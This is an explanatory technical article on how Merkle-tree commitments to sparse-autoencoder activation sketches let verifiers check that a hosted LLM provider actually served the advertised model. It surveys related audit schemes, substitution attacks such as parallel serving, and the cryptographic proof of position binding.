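# How Merkle pre-commitment binds an AI provider to a model trace

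## Hosted models, activation traces and checks that come too late

Most people who use a large language model send their text to a company, the provider, which runs the model on its own hardware and charges for the reply. The customer picks the model by name, but only the provider can see which model produced the reply. Merkle pre-commitment is a method for auditing that hidden step. The provider publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model's internal computation before it learns which parts an auditor will inspect. It must later reveal those parts and show that they match the fingerprint.

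The advertised model, M, is the one the provider claims to serve. The substitute, M', is the model, usually a cheaper one, that a dishonest provider runs instead. A session is one input x and the text y that the provider returns for it. The verifier is whoever checks the provider's claim, whether a customer, an outside auditor or a marketplace that resells the service.

Providers substitute models mostly to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an audit study from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a provider that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but answers from the 70-billion-parameter version. A less visible option is quantization, in which the provider keeps the same model but stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. This saves memory and often makes the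 model faster. Some substitutions happen for operational reasons, such as moving requests to a less busy machine that holds another variant. Whatever the reason, a researcher who reports results for one model may have measured another, and a change that leaves the prose looking normal can still alter the model's safety behaviour.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 "shadow APIs" (unofficial services that pass requests on to upstream models), documents undisclosed model substitution and downgraded capability. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a related worry called "fairwashing", in which a provider serves users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one under audit.

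### What the text gives away

Replies carry some trace of the model that produced them. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier told different models apart by their prose about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. When they used the same kind of classifier to tell four models from their quantized copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

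Their other text tests did little better against a careful cheat. When asked who it is, a model gives at most its family name and developer. Questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked. Benchmark scores barely change when a model is quantized. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Exact comparison of outputs is too strict. Across 100 prompts, with random sampling switched off, no commercial service reproduced the text that the same model generated on the Berkeley group's own machines, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a provider substituted another model.

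The group also ran a statistical test that compares many replies from the service with many from a reference copy. In simulations with large Llama models, when a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider by chance. Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each token it writes, gave a stronger signal, but many providers do not release them and they vary somewhat with hardware and software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* is harsher in its version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, than in its first version, and describes software-only methods as "fundamentally unreliable".

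That verdict now looks too sweeping for text tests, because a customer with enough queries can sometimes detect a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), which uses only the returned text, kept its false-alarm rate at or below 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When only 10% of replies were substituted, it detected the substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares services with reference fingerprints of 16 models and covers both full substitution and mixed routing.

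No text test provides evidence about a particular session, and a pass is weak evidence about the service as a whole. The shadow-API audit treats a pass as absence of evidence of substitution, not proof of authenticity. Cai and colleagues also describe a simple countermeasure, in which the provider recognises likely audit prompts, for example by matching them against known benchmarks, and sends those to M and everything else to M'.

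One stronger guarantee is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, but generating the proof for a single prompt to a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 800 seconds. Another is secure hardware that attests to the software it runs. This adds far less overhead (Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests), but the provider has to install it and the customer has to trust the chip maker. Several research groups have therefore looked for a middle option, using evidence from inside the model that can be collected with little overhead while it serves customers.

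### Activations and traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The phrase "The cat sat" might become three tokens, at positions 1, 2 and 3. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every position. The list at one layer and position is also called a hidden state.

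Anchuri and colleagues give the standard rule for a single artificial neuron j:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the activations that feed into the neuron, the $w_{ij}$ are the model's weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The same input can produce different activations in two models because their weights differ. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and −1.0. If its weights in M are 2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the activation is 0.5. If its weights in M' are 2 and 1.5, the sum is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the activation is 0.

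An invented model with two layers and two neurons per layer might produce this for the three tokens:

| | Position 1, "The" | Position 2, "cat" | Position 3, "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.5, 0.0 | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.9 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.0, 1.4 | 0.6, 0.2 |

The twelve numbers together are the trace. Real traces are much larger. The hidden state of Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers for each token, so one layer over a session of 100 tokens produces 819,200 numbers, and the model has many layers. That is too much data to send with each reply, so practical schemes record a summary or reveal only a sample.

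A full session trace covers both the customer's prompt x and the model's reply y, because each token the model generates takes the next position and gets its own activations. Activations from the prompt alone can show that some model processed x, but not what generated y.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

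These properties let a hash serve as a commitment, much like a sealed envelope. On Monday the provider hashes the twelve numbers in the table and publishes the 32-byte result. On Tuesday the verifier asks for the numbers, hashes what it receives and compares the result with the published hash. If the provider has changed the last 0.2 to 0.3, the hashes differ and the verifier rejects the numbers.

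A cryptographic commitment is *binding* if the sender cannot later open it to a different value, and *hiding* if the receiver cannot read the value before the sender opens it. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding. If the committed value is a single digit, for example, the receiver can hash all ten digits and see which one matches. To prevent this, the sender adds a long random string to the input before hashing and reveals it when opening the commitment.

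Auditing a provider relies on the commitment's binding property. The hiding property matters mainly to a provider that wants to keep its model confidential, and any activations it opens in the clear will still leak something about the model, as Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge for their own protocol.

A commitment prevents the provider from changing the trace later, but separate evidence is needed to show that the trace came from M and belongs to the text the customer received. The provider could commit to the trace of the wrong model, or to random numbers, and the commitment would bind it just as firmly.

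### SVIP: a secret test of the hidden state

SVIP ("secret-based verifiable LLM inference protocol") was an early attempt to check a model from its hidden states with little overhead, and it uses no commitment. Sun, Li and colleagues designed it in *SVIP* (2024) for marketplaces where individuals and small companies rent out computing power to run openly available models. They found that output text did not reliably identify the model. A classifier they trained to tell Llama-2-13B from six smaller models by their text accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' outputs as Llama-2-13B's.

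The protocol relies on a platform that prepares the test once and shares it among many users. For each prompt it runs as follows.

1. The user holds a secret s, a string of 48 bits. The provider receives only an encoded version of it.
2. The provider runs M on the prompt x and takes the hidden states of the last layer. It feeds these, with the encoded secret, through a small extra network and returns the output, a vector z of about 4 kilobytes, along with the reply.
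3. The user applies a second small network f to z, which yields a predicted label.
4. The user computes the correct label ℓ(x, s) from the prompt and the secret, and accepts if the two labels lie close together: $\lVert f(z) - \ell(x,s)\rVert_2 < \eta$.

The platform trains the networks so that the prediction is right for hidden states from M and wrong for those from other models. It sets the threshold η so that about 5% of honest answers fail.

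The secret is meant to stop forgery. In a first version without one, a provider could compute the correct label itself and then search for any vector that yielded it, without using a language model. Sun and colleagues found that this worked 99.90% of the time. With the secret, the provider does not know which label the vector must yield.

Tests of SVIP used five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters and six substitutes of at most 7 billion. On conversations like those in the training data, the check rejected honest providers less than 5% of the time and accepted substitutes less than 3% of the time. Error rates were higher on other kinds of prompt. Rejections of honest providers reached 16% for one model on short factual questions, and acceptance of substitutes reached 6.5% on a set of toxic prompts. A user can reduce these errors by averaging over many prompts. If both error rates stay below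 5% and the prompts are independent, using 30 prompts brings the chance of a wrong verdict below one in 100,000.

Sun and colleagues also attacked their own scheme. A provider can train an adapter, a small network that converts the hidden states of M' into imitations of M's. For Llama-2-13B, the adapter succeeded less than half the time with up to 400 sample prompts under one secret. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same was true with up to 600 or 800 prompts, depending on the substitute. The platform therefore changes the secret after a few hundred prompts. A provider can also pose as many users, collect pairs of secrets and encodings, and learn to reverse the encoding. This attack succeeded less than half the time with 200,000 pairs, after which the platform should retrain everything. The paper claims no strict cryptographic guarantee, but the evidence supports the narrower claim that the vector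 is hard to fake without running M.

But SVIP tests only the hidden states of the prompt, so a provider can pass the check by running M on x, returning a genuine vector and letting M' write the reply. The SVIP paper does not include this attack, though its discussion of future work suggests that activations covering both prompt and reply might add security under some threat models.

### Parallel serving

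The loophole grows when the verifier asks for evidence only occasionally, after the customer has received the reply. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, treats this as the central weakness of checks made after service. The attack that exploits it is called parallel serving.

1. A customer sends x. The provider runs M' and returns y. M has not run at all.
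2. Later, the verifier selects this session and asks for a value derived from M's hidden state.
3. The provider now runs M on the stored session and computes exactly what an honest provider would have computed.
4. The verifier tests the value and accepts it, as often as it would accept an honest provider's.

A more accurate test does not help, because the value is genuine. A secret does not help either, because the provider is not forging anything. Averaging over many sessions makes the problem worse, since thirty honest-looking answers leave the verifier almost certain of a false conclusion.

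The arithmetic favours the cheat. Let a session cost c on M and c' on M', and let the verifier check a fraction q of sessions. An honest provider pays c per session. The parallel server pays

$$c' + qc$$

because it runs M' for everyone and M only for the checks. With a 1% audit rate it pays for M on 1% of sessions. If M' costs a tenth as much as M, the total is 0.11c, and the provider keeps 89% of what honest service would have cost. The verifier would have to check 90% of all sessions before the fraud stopped saving money.

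Liu presents SVIP as a scheme of this kind, with a secret linear projection that the provider returns on demand after service, but Sun and colleagues' extra network is a four-layer transformer, and the provider returns its vector with every prompt. A provider cheating under SVIP as published must therefore run M over each prompt, and saves only the computation needed to write the reply. That can still be most of the computation, because a model reads a whole prompt in one pass but needs a further pass for each token it writes. The 1% figure applies to a variant in which the verifier requests vectors for a sample of sessions. Liu's later experiment used parallel serving to defeat an SVIP-style baseline of this sampled kind.

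In either version, the provider can produce its evidence separately from the reply, and with on-demand checks it can wait until it knows which sessions will be checked. Merkle pre-commitment would instead require the provider to fix its trace for every session before it learns what the verifier will ask to see.

Liu's April 2026 preprint proposes that. At each token position, the provider runs one layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained encoder that rewrites them as a few active features out of many thousands, and keeps the 32 strongest. It then hashes these features into a Merkle tree, which condenses many items into a single hash, and publishes that hash with the reply. The verifier does not choose which positions the provider must open until the hash is published. Liu tested the scheme on models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, while the service that motivates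 it has 70 billion, and concedes that the commitment does not by itself prove that the opened features were computed from x and y.

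## How activations are turned into a Merkle root

In Liu's scheme, the provider starts with an ordinary run of the model M on the prompt x and the reply y, and records the hidden state at a single layer, called the probe layer. The probe layer's number is public and the same for every session. The experiments used layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-9B, the hidden state $h_t$ at position t has 3,584 numbers.

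The provider then feeds $h_t$ to the encoder E of a publicly released SAE:

$$f_t = E(h_t)$$

The numbers in $f_t$ are the features. The encoder computes each one from $h_t$ much as a neuron computes its activation, and sets low results to zero. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, with an average of 114 active at each position. For Qwen3-1.7B, the experiments used a transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE and has an encoder that serves the same purpose here.

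The trace sketch lists each of the 32 strongest features as a pair of feature number and value. Suppose a small encoder with six features returns 0, 2.31, 0, 0.40, 0 and 1.2345. If the provider keeps the top two, the sketch is (2, 2.31) and (6, 1.2345). The provider also rounds the values to bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so 1.2345 becomes 1.234375. The other value, 2.31, becomes 2.3125.

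A sketch takes 192 bytes, with four bytes for each feature number and two for each value. The full hidden state of Gemma-2-9B takes 7,168 bytes in the same 16-bit format, about 37 times as much. But at a typical position the sketch drops about 82 of the 114 active features, and a difference between two models that appears only in those features does not affect the commitment.

### What goes into a leaf

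For each position the provider hashes the sketch together with a description of the session:

$$\text{leaf}_t = H(\text{"LEAF"} \,\|\, \text{meta} \,\|\, t \,\|\, \text{sketch}_t)$$

H is SHA-256, and the double bar joins pieces of data end to end. The number t ties the sketch to its position, so the provider cannot use the sketch from position 3 to answer a request for position 5. The meta string has seven fields, which are the same at every position of a session.

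| Field in meta | What a provider could do without it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Present a tree it built for one model as the tree of another |
| SAE release | Choose afterwards which SAE the feature numbers refer to (feature 4,071 means something different in each) |
| Layer number | Pass off features from layer 12 as features from layer 14 |
| H(x), the hash of the prompt | Answer with the trace of a different prompt |
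| H(y), the hash of the reply | Commit to M's trace of M's own reply after sending the customer a different one |
| Nonce, a number for one-time use | Reuse an old tree when a prompt and its reply both repeat |
| Provider's public key | Copy another provider's root and present it as its own |

The verifier already has most of this information. It can hash its own copy of x and y, fill in the advertised model and the published settings, and compute the leaf from those. If the provider built its leaves from anything else, the hashes will not match.

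These fields are labels, though, so a provider that ran M' can write M's name in the first one. The fields only prevent the provider from moving a finished tree to another session, model or layer. In parallel commitment, the provider runs M over a reply that M' wrote, and H(y) doesn't prevent this either.

Every leaf contains H(y), so the provider cannot hash any leaf until the reply is complete. It can compute the sketches as the model generates the reply, but not the root. If the provider streams the reply, the customer will have read most of it before the root exists. This is harmless as long as the root still comes before the opening request.

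Liu does not specify who picks the nonce or how to separate the fields, so an implementer would have to decide. If the provider picks the nonce, the verifier has to remember old nonces to notice a repeat, whereas a customer who sends a fresh nonce with the prompt knows that the provider could not have built the tree earlier. The fields need fixed lengths or separators because otherwise model "qwen-1" at layer "14" and model "qwen-11" at layer "4" both give the string "qwen-114". The word "LEAF" distinguishes leaf hashes from hashes higher up the tree, so that nobody can present an upper node as a leaf. Upper nodes usually get their own tag too, but the paper does not specify how the provider hashes them.

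Including a public key in a leaf doesn't prove who published the root, because anyone can copy the key. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce a valid signature. Without a signature, a provider that fails an audit can deny that it published the root, and a rival can make up a bad root and attribute it to the provider. Signing the root along with the session's details addresses both problems. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in a protocol for networks of independent machines that each run part of a model. The machine that computes a hidden state signs its root together with a hash of the request, the machine's place in the sequence and the token number. The scheduler that forwards the state adds a second signature. If the two records later disagree, the signatures show who changed what.

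### A tree of eight positions

With the leaves in hand, the provider hashes them in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and goes on until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so the following example uses a toy hash that returns a number from 0 to 99:

$$g(a,b) = (31a + 17b + 5) \bmod 100$$

This example uses the function g(a, b) = (31a + 17b + 5) mod 100, where "mod 100" means keeping the last two digits. Each sketch is a single number, and the leaves omit meta. The leaf for position 5, with sketch 58, is g(5, 58). Since 31 × 5 + 17 × 58 + 5 = 1,146, the leaf is 46. The provider combines two neighbouring hashes with the same function.

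| Position | Sketch | Leaf | Hash of two leaves | Hash of four leaves | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 44 | 23 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 47 | | | |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 62 | | |
| 4 | 33 | 90 | | | |
| 5 | 58 | 46 | 47 | 26 | |
| 6 | 21 | 48 | | | |
| 7 | 90 | 52 | 92 | | |
| 8 | 66 | 75 | | | |

The provider publishes 60. Later the verifier asks for position 5. The provider reveals the sketch, 58, and the authentication path, which consists of the sibling hashes the verifier needs on the way up: 48 (the leaf at position 6), 92 (positions 7 and 8) and 23 (positions 1 to 4). The verifier computes

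1. g(5, 58) = 46, the leaf,
2. g(46, 48) = 47,
3. g(47, 92) = 26,
4. g(23, 26) = 60, which matches the published root.

In the last step, the sibling comes first because position 5 is in the right half of the tree. The verifier determines this order from the position number, so the provider cannot choose it.

If the provider now claims that the sketch was 59, the same steps give 63, 74, 63 and 89, and the verifier rejects the opening. A dishonest provider could still defeat the toy hash by also sending 17 in place of the sibling 48. Since g(63, 17) is also 47, the rest of the calculation would end at 60. The binding property depends on the fact that nobody knows how to find such a replacement for SHA-256.

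The verifier never saw the other seven sketches, and it computed four hashes while the provider computed fifteen. This gap grows with the number of positions n, because building a tree takes 2n − 1 hashes (when n is a power of two) but a path contains only $\log_2 n$. A session of 1,024 positions needs a path of 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and a session of a million positions needs 20 hashes. If the number of positions is not a power of two, the provider can fill the empty places with dummy leaves. Openings can also share hashes. If positions 5 and 6 are both opened in the example, hashes 92 and 23 are enough for both.

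### Bytes and milliseconds

Liu reports that the scheme adds 224 bytes to each request and describes them as the root plus the feature numbers and values at each opened position. The paper does not itemise the total, but it matches 32 bytes for the root plus 32 × (4 + 2) = 192 bytes for one sketch. This excludes the authentication path, which the verifier needs to connect the sketch to the root, so 224 bytes is not enough for a complete opening. At 1,024 positions, one opening with its path brings the total to 544 bytes, and four openings bring it to at most 2,080. These totals are still small, so the omission does not count against the scheme.

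The provider's extra work is the encoding and hashing. On an Nvidia L4 graphics processor, this added 18.5% to the time of a forward pass when it handled one request at a time, and 2.1% when it handled 32 together. The paper's abstract gives only the lower figure. That figure is fair for a busy service, which would normally process requests in batches, but a provider with little traffic would have an overhead closer to 18.5%.

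The amount of added computation also depends on the SAE's width. For Gemma-2-9B, the encoder maps 3,584 inputs to 131,072 features, which takes about 470 million multiplications per position. The model itself needs roughly nine billion, so the encoder alone adds about 5% to the arithmetic. Liu gives no separate timing for that model, so the 2.1% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

### Why the provider keeps the sketches

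The provider generally has to keep the sketches until any opening request comes, because running the model again may not give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size, the software or the hardware changes.

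Rounding to bf16 hides only some of these differences. For example, 1.2382 and 1.2383 lie on either side of a rounding boundary and become 1.234375 and 1.2421875. A tiny change can also swap the 32nd strongest feature with the 33rd. Liu measured a typical drift of about 2% between honest runs in different settings, which is larger than a bf16 rounding step. A single changed bit changes the leaf, and an honest provider then fails the hash check.

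The verifier therefore checks that the opened sketch matches the root exactly, but allows some tolerance when it compares the values with what M should produce. Wang and colleagues likewise rule out exact comparison across machines and accept hidden states that agree to within a threshold. The provider can pass the exact check only if it has kept the bits it hashed. It doesn't need to keep the tree, because it can rebuild the tree from those bits.

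Liu's sketches need only modest storage. A session of 1,024 positions takes about 197 kilobytes, so a million such sessions a day take about 197 gigabytes. The provider has to keep the sketches for as long as an audit is possible, and the paper sets no limit on that period. A deployment would need to set one. It would also need to count a missing sketch as a failed audit, because otherwise a dishonest provider could discard any sketches that would expose it.

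### Committing to more than a sketch

Anchuri and colleagues put whole rows of activations into the leaves because their test recomputes a neuron and needs all of its inputs. The tree does not depend on SAE features. For Llama-2-7B, they commit to 192 tensors (blocks of numbers), each with 64 rows of 4,096 values. That makes 12,288 leaves and about 50 million values, or 100 megabytes at two bytes a value. They seem to have used four bytes, which would double the total. A proof opens one row from each tensor, and 192 × 4,096 × 4 bytes is 3.14 megabytes, exactly the size they report for the opened activations.

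Hashing all this into a commitment took just 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop machine with an Nvidia RTX 3090, partly because the provider commits to the input of each matrix multiplication but not the output. Communication and storage are more demanding. General-purpose compression cuts the opened activations to 1.6 megabytes, but the proof must also contain the matching model weights, which bring it to about 3.4 megabytes. The Merkle paths account for only about 100 kilobytes of the activation part. If a provider had to keep its traces for a later audit, a million requests of this size would fill at least 100 terabytes.

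Wang and colleagues instead make every number in a hidden state its own leaf. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the path to one number has 12 hashes, so the provider sends 384 bytes of path to open perhaps two bytes of data. This suits their setting, where a program on a blockchain checks a few sampled numbers and every byte it handles costs money. But each machine must compute 8,191 hashes per token for such a state, compared with about two for Liu's sketches.

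Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, replace the hashes with polynomials. Suppose the provider wants to commit to the values 3 and 5. It finds a polynomial that takes these values at X = 1 and X = 2, namely f(X) = 2X + 1. The commitment is f(τ), where τ is a number that nobody is supposed to know. The provider has τ only in an encrypted form that lets it compute an encrypted f(τ). To open the first value, it subtracts 3 from f(X) and divides by X − 1. The division leaves no remainder because f(1) really is 3, and the quotient, here q(X) = 2, serves as the proof. The verifier checks, still in encrypted form, that

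$$f(\tau) - 3 = q(\tau)\,(\tau - 1)$$

If τ were 10, this equation would be 21 − 3 = 2 × 9. If a provider falsely claims that f(1) = 4, the division leaves a remainder, and a provider that does not know τ has no feasible way to find a number that passes the check.

Someone has to choose τ at the start and then destroy it. A provider that learned that τ is 10 could solve 21 − 4 = q × 9 for q and open the commitment to a false value. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised setup breaks binding. Several parties can generate τ jointly to reduce the risk. A Merkle tree needs no such secret, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the provider and the verifier distrust each other.

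The polynomial scheme needs no sibling hashes, and the verifier can check some linear relations between tensors using only their commitments, which isn't possible with hashes because hashing destroys the linear structure. But finding the polynomial takes a lot of computation. Baser and colleagues reduce it by giving the polynomial one variable for each axis of the tensor. Rearranging 4,096 values from a line into a square grid cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. They then arrange the commitments in what they call a Terkle tree, so that a single root can cover a whole conversation.

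On Llama-2-13B, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds after an inference of about 10 seconds, and verification took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. Each inference adds 880 bytes of traffic, in addition to a one-time download of 80.6 megabytes of public parameters. The tensors take up 33.1 mebibytes per token, or about 33 gibibytes for 1,024 tokens, so the scheme is practical only if the verifier sends its challenge soon after the reply.

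The paper's comparison with Merkle trees is somewhat suspect. It reports verification times of 17 seconds for a Merkle tree and 12 milliseconds for a Terkle tree, both with 64 children per node. With 16.8 million leaves, a path in such a Merkle tree has 252 hashes, while a path in an ordinary binary tree has 24, or 768 bytes. A laptop can compute even 252 hashes in far less than a second, so the 17 seconds are hard to explain. Baser and colleagues do note that Terkle trees are less efficient when each node has few children.

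The verifier uses M's weights to recompute sampled entries and test whether the opened values came from M. In the experiments on Llama-2-13B, this caught 96.02% of attacks.

### Salts and what an opening reveals

A leaf that holds a single 16-bit number is easy to guess, because a computer can hash all 65,536 possible values in a fraction of a second. When the provider opens one such number, the path includes the hash of its neighbour, so a verifier can work out the neighbour too. Liu's sketches are much harder to guess, because there are more than $2^{300}$ ways to choose 32 features out of 16,384 (the number in the SAE for Gemma-2-2B), before counting their values. A verifier would need a close copy of M to narrow down the possibilities.

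The remedy is again a long random string in the hashed data. Each leaf needs its own, called a salt and written $r_t$:

$$\text{leaf}_t = H(\text{"LEAF"} \,\|\, \text{meta} \,\|\, t \,\|\, \text{sketch}_t \,\|\, r_t)$$

Liu's formula has no salt. The nonce cannot serve as a salt because it is the same in every leaf and the verifier learns it with the first opening. A separate salt for each leaf would add 32 bytes to each opening. The provider need not store the salts, since it can derive them all from one secret key.

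The hashes of the prompt and the reply, H(x) and H(y), also need a salt if an outside auditor sees them without the text. Otherwise, an auditor who suspects that a patient asked a particular question, or that the reply was a plain "yes", can hash the guess and compare. A salt elsewhere in the leaf does not prevent this, because H(x) and H(y) are visible in meta. The random string has to be hashed together with the prompt and with the reply, and the customer needs a copy of it.

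Salts protect only unopened leaves. An opened sketch contains 32 features of M's hidden state, and the verifier can use the public SAE to approximately reconstruct the state from them. Over many audits, this could help a competitor imitate the model. Liu avoids this problem by assuming in the threat model that M and its SAE are already public, but most commercial flagship models are not. Anchuri and colleagues disclose more, because their openings include complete rows of activations and some of the model's weights. They propose adding zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a check succeeded without revealing the values, but have not built that version.

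Opening a sketch may also compromise customers' privacy. SAE features often correspond to recognisable topics, so an auditor may be able to tell what a conversation was about without seeing the prompt.

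## Why a published root cannot be opened two ways

An opening is worth checking only if the provider had no choice about what it contained. Position binding removes this choice, and cryptographers define it through a game in which a player tries to cheat. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version of the game. ROM stands for random-oracle model, an idealised picture of a hash function. With the provider as the cheating player, the game runs as follows.

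1. The provider computes for as long as it likes, but it can evaluate the hash function only a feasible number of times.
2. It outputs a root R, a position t, two values v and v', and an authentication path for each value.
3. It wins if v and v' differ and the verifier's check accepts both openings against R.

A scheme is position binding if every provider's chance of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the hash length λ grows.

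In this game, the provider chooses the root and need not build a proper tree. Christ and colleagues also define security for accumulators, which commit to an unordered set, but that definition assumes an honest party computes the commitment. This weaker guarantee would not help in an audit, because the party under suspicion computes the root.

### From two openings to a collision

A provider that wins the game has also found a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. To see why, let $a_0$ be the leaf hash that the verifier computes from v, $a_1$ the hash it computes one level up, and so on to $a_d$ at the top, where d is the number of sibling hashes in the path. Let $a'_0, \dots, a'_d$ be the hashes it computes from v'. Both openings are valid, so

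$$a_d = a'_d = R$$

If $a_0 = a'_0$, then the leaf data containing v and the leaf data containing v' have the same hash, which is a collision.

If $a_0 \neq a'_0$, the two sequences start with different values and end with the same one, so there is a first level $j$ at which $a_j = a'_j$, while $a_{j-1} \neq a'_{j-1}$. The verifier computed $a_j$ by hashing $a_{j-1}$ with a sibling, and $a'_j$ by hashing $a'_{j-1}$ with a sibling. The position number $t$ determines which side the sibling goes on, so $a_{j-1}$ and $a'_{j-1}$ occupy the same place in their pairs. The two pairs are therefore different inputs with the same hash.

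The toy tree has eight positions and three levels above its leaves. Its root is 60, and position 5 holds the sketch 58. Because the toy hash g is weak, a provider can also open position 5 to 59 by sending the siblings 48, 31 and 23 instead of 48, 92 and 23.

| Level | Opening to 58 | Opening to 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | g(5, 58) = 46 | g(5, 59) = 63 |
| Two leaves | g(46, 48) = 47 | g(63, 48) = 74 |
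| Four leaves | g(47, 92) = 26 | g(74, 31) = 26 |
| Root | g(23, 26) = 60 | g(23, 26) = 60 |

The columns first agree at 26, and the collision is g(47, 92) = g(74, 31). In the earlier forgery, which replaced the sibling 48 with 17, the collision was one level lower, at g(46, 48) = g(63, 17) = 47.

Following both paths takes 2(d + 1) hash evaluations, or 22 for a session of 1,024 positions, so a provider that could open a root two ways could produce a SHA-256 collision with almost no extra work. Baser and colleagues' definition, read literally, also counts two different proofs of the same value as a break. Merkle trees meet that stricter standard too, because two different paths for one value must also contain a collision.

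### How hard a SHA-256 collision is to find

SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so collisions exist. Position binding depends on nobody being able to find one. After q evaluations on different inputs there are about $q^2/2$ pairs of outputs. If the outputs behave like random numbers, each pair matches with probability $2^{-256}$, and the chance of a collision is roughly

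$$\frac{q^2}{2^{257}}$$

For $q = 2^{80}$ this is $2^{-97}$. A collision becomes likely only at around $2^{128}$ evaluations. A machine computing $10^{21}$ hashes a second would take about 20 minutes to compute $2^{80}$ hashes and about 11 billion years to compute $2^{128}$.

An honest provider is also very unlikely to produce a collision by accident. If it runs a million sessions of 1,024 positions a day, it computes about $2^{39}$ hashes in a year, and the chance that any two of them collide is about $2^{-178}$.

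The estimates assume that an attacker can do no better than hash inputs until a match appears. Nobody has published a practical shortcut for full SHA-256, but researchers did find faster attacks on two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a long-lived audit scheme should be able to switch to another function. It should also keep its hashes at full length. Cutting them to 128 bits would halve the size of every path, but it would reduce the work of finding a collision to $2^{64}$ evaluations, which the same machine could do in a fraction of a second.

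### Details that break the argument

The proof relies on the tree's format to guarantee several properties. Without them, a provider can sometimes open a position two ways without a collision.

The step for equal leaf hashes assumes that different values produce different leaf data, so the numbers in a sketch need fixed widths or separators, as the metadata fields do. Otherwise, feature 1 with value 23 and feature 12 with value 3 could both be encoded as "123", and the provider could later claim either reading.

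Liu's preprint defines the sketch as a set but gives neither an order for its entries nor a rule against repeats. If a sketch could list feature 7 twice with different values, software that keeps the first entry and software that keeps the last would test different sketches from the same opening. Sorting the entries by feature number and rejecting repeats would prevent this. The preprint also describes the leaf in three inconsistent ways. The main formula includes the "LEAF" tag, a diagram omits it, and a list of parameters includes the prompt, the reply, the model identifier, the position and the sketch but no nonce or layer number. If the provider and the auditor followed different descriptions, they would compute different roots from the same trace, and an honest provider would fail its audit.

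Another assumption is that the verifier works out left and right from the position number. This is necessary even though Liu's leaves contain t. If the verifier accepts whatever order the provider sends, the provider can put two leaves labelled 5 in different parts of the tree, each with its own sketch, and open whichever suits it. Either opening will pass, because both leaves are in the tree. A Merkle tree checked this way is no better than an accumulator, which, as Christ and colleagues note, doesn't tie its elements to positions.

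The tree's size matters too, because the proof compares two paths of the same length. In a tree of four leaves, the path from the root to position 3 goes right, then left. In a tree of eight, it goes left, right, left and ends at a different place. A provider can build a lopsided tree with a leaf labelled 3 at each of these places. Once it knows which sketch it would rather reveal, it can claim that the session had four positions or eight, whichever size leads to that sketch.

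Certificate Transparency, a public log system for spotting wrongly issued website certificates, prevents this by having each log sign the tree's size together with its root. RFC 6962, the system's 2013 standard, introduced this rule. Its 2021 successor, RFC 9162, keeps the rule and specifies a check that rejects any path whose length does not fit the stated size. Liu's metadata has no field for size. The verifier could instead count the reply's tokens, if the protocol specified whether prompt positions also get leaves.

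The toy tree has no prefixes, such as Liu's "LEAF", to distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Its root is g(23, 26), which is also the value of a leaf for position 23 with sketch 26. A provider free to choose the path length could present the root as a leaf with an empty path. Both RFCs put a byte of value 0 before a leaf's data and a byte of value 1 before a pair of hashes, so that no input can be both a leaf and an inner node.

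Position binding holds even without prefixes if the verifier enforces a fixed depth, as in Baser and colleagues' definition of Merkle trees. The prefixes still add little overhead and protect against a verifier that fails to check the length. Even if the inner nodes in Liu's scheme have no tag, a pair of SHA-256 hashes takes 64 bytes while a leaf takes more than 192, so a verifier that enforces the leaf format can tell them apart.

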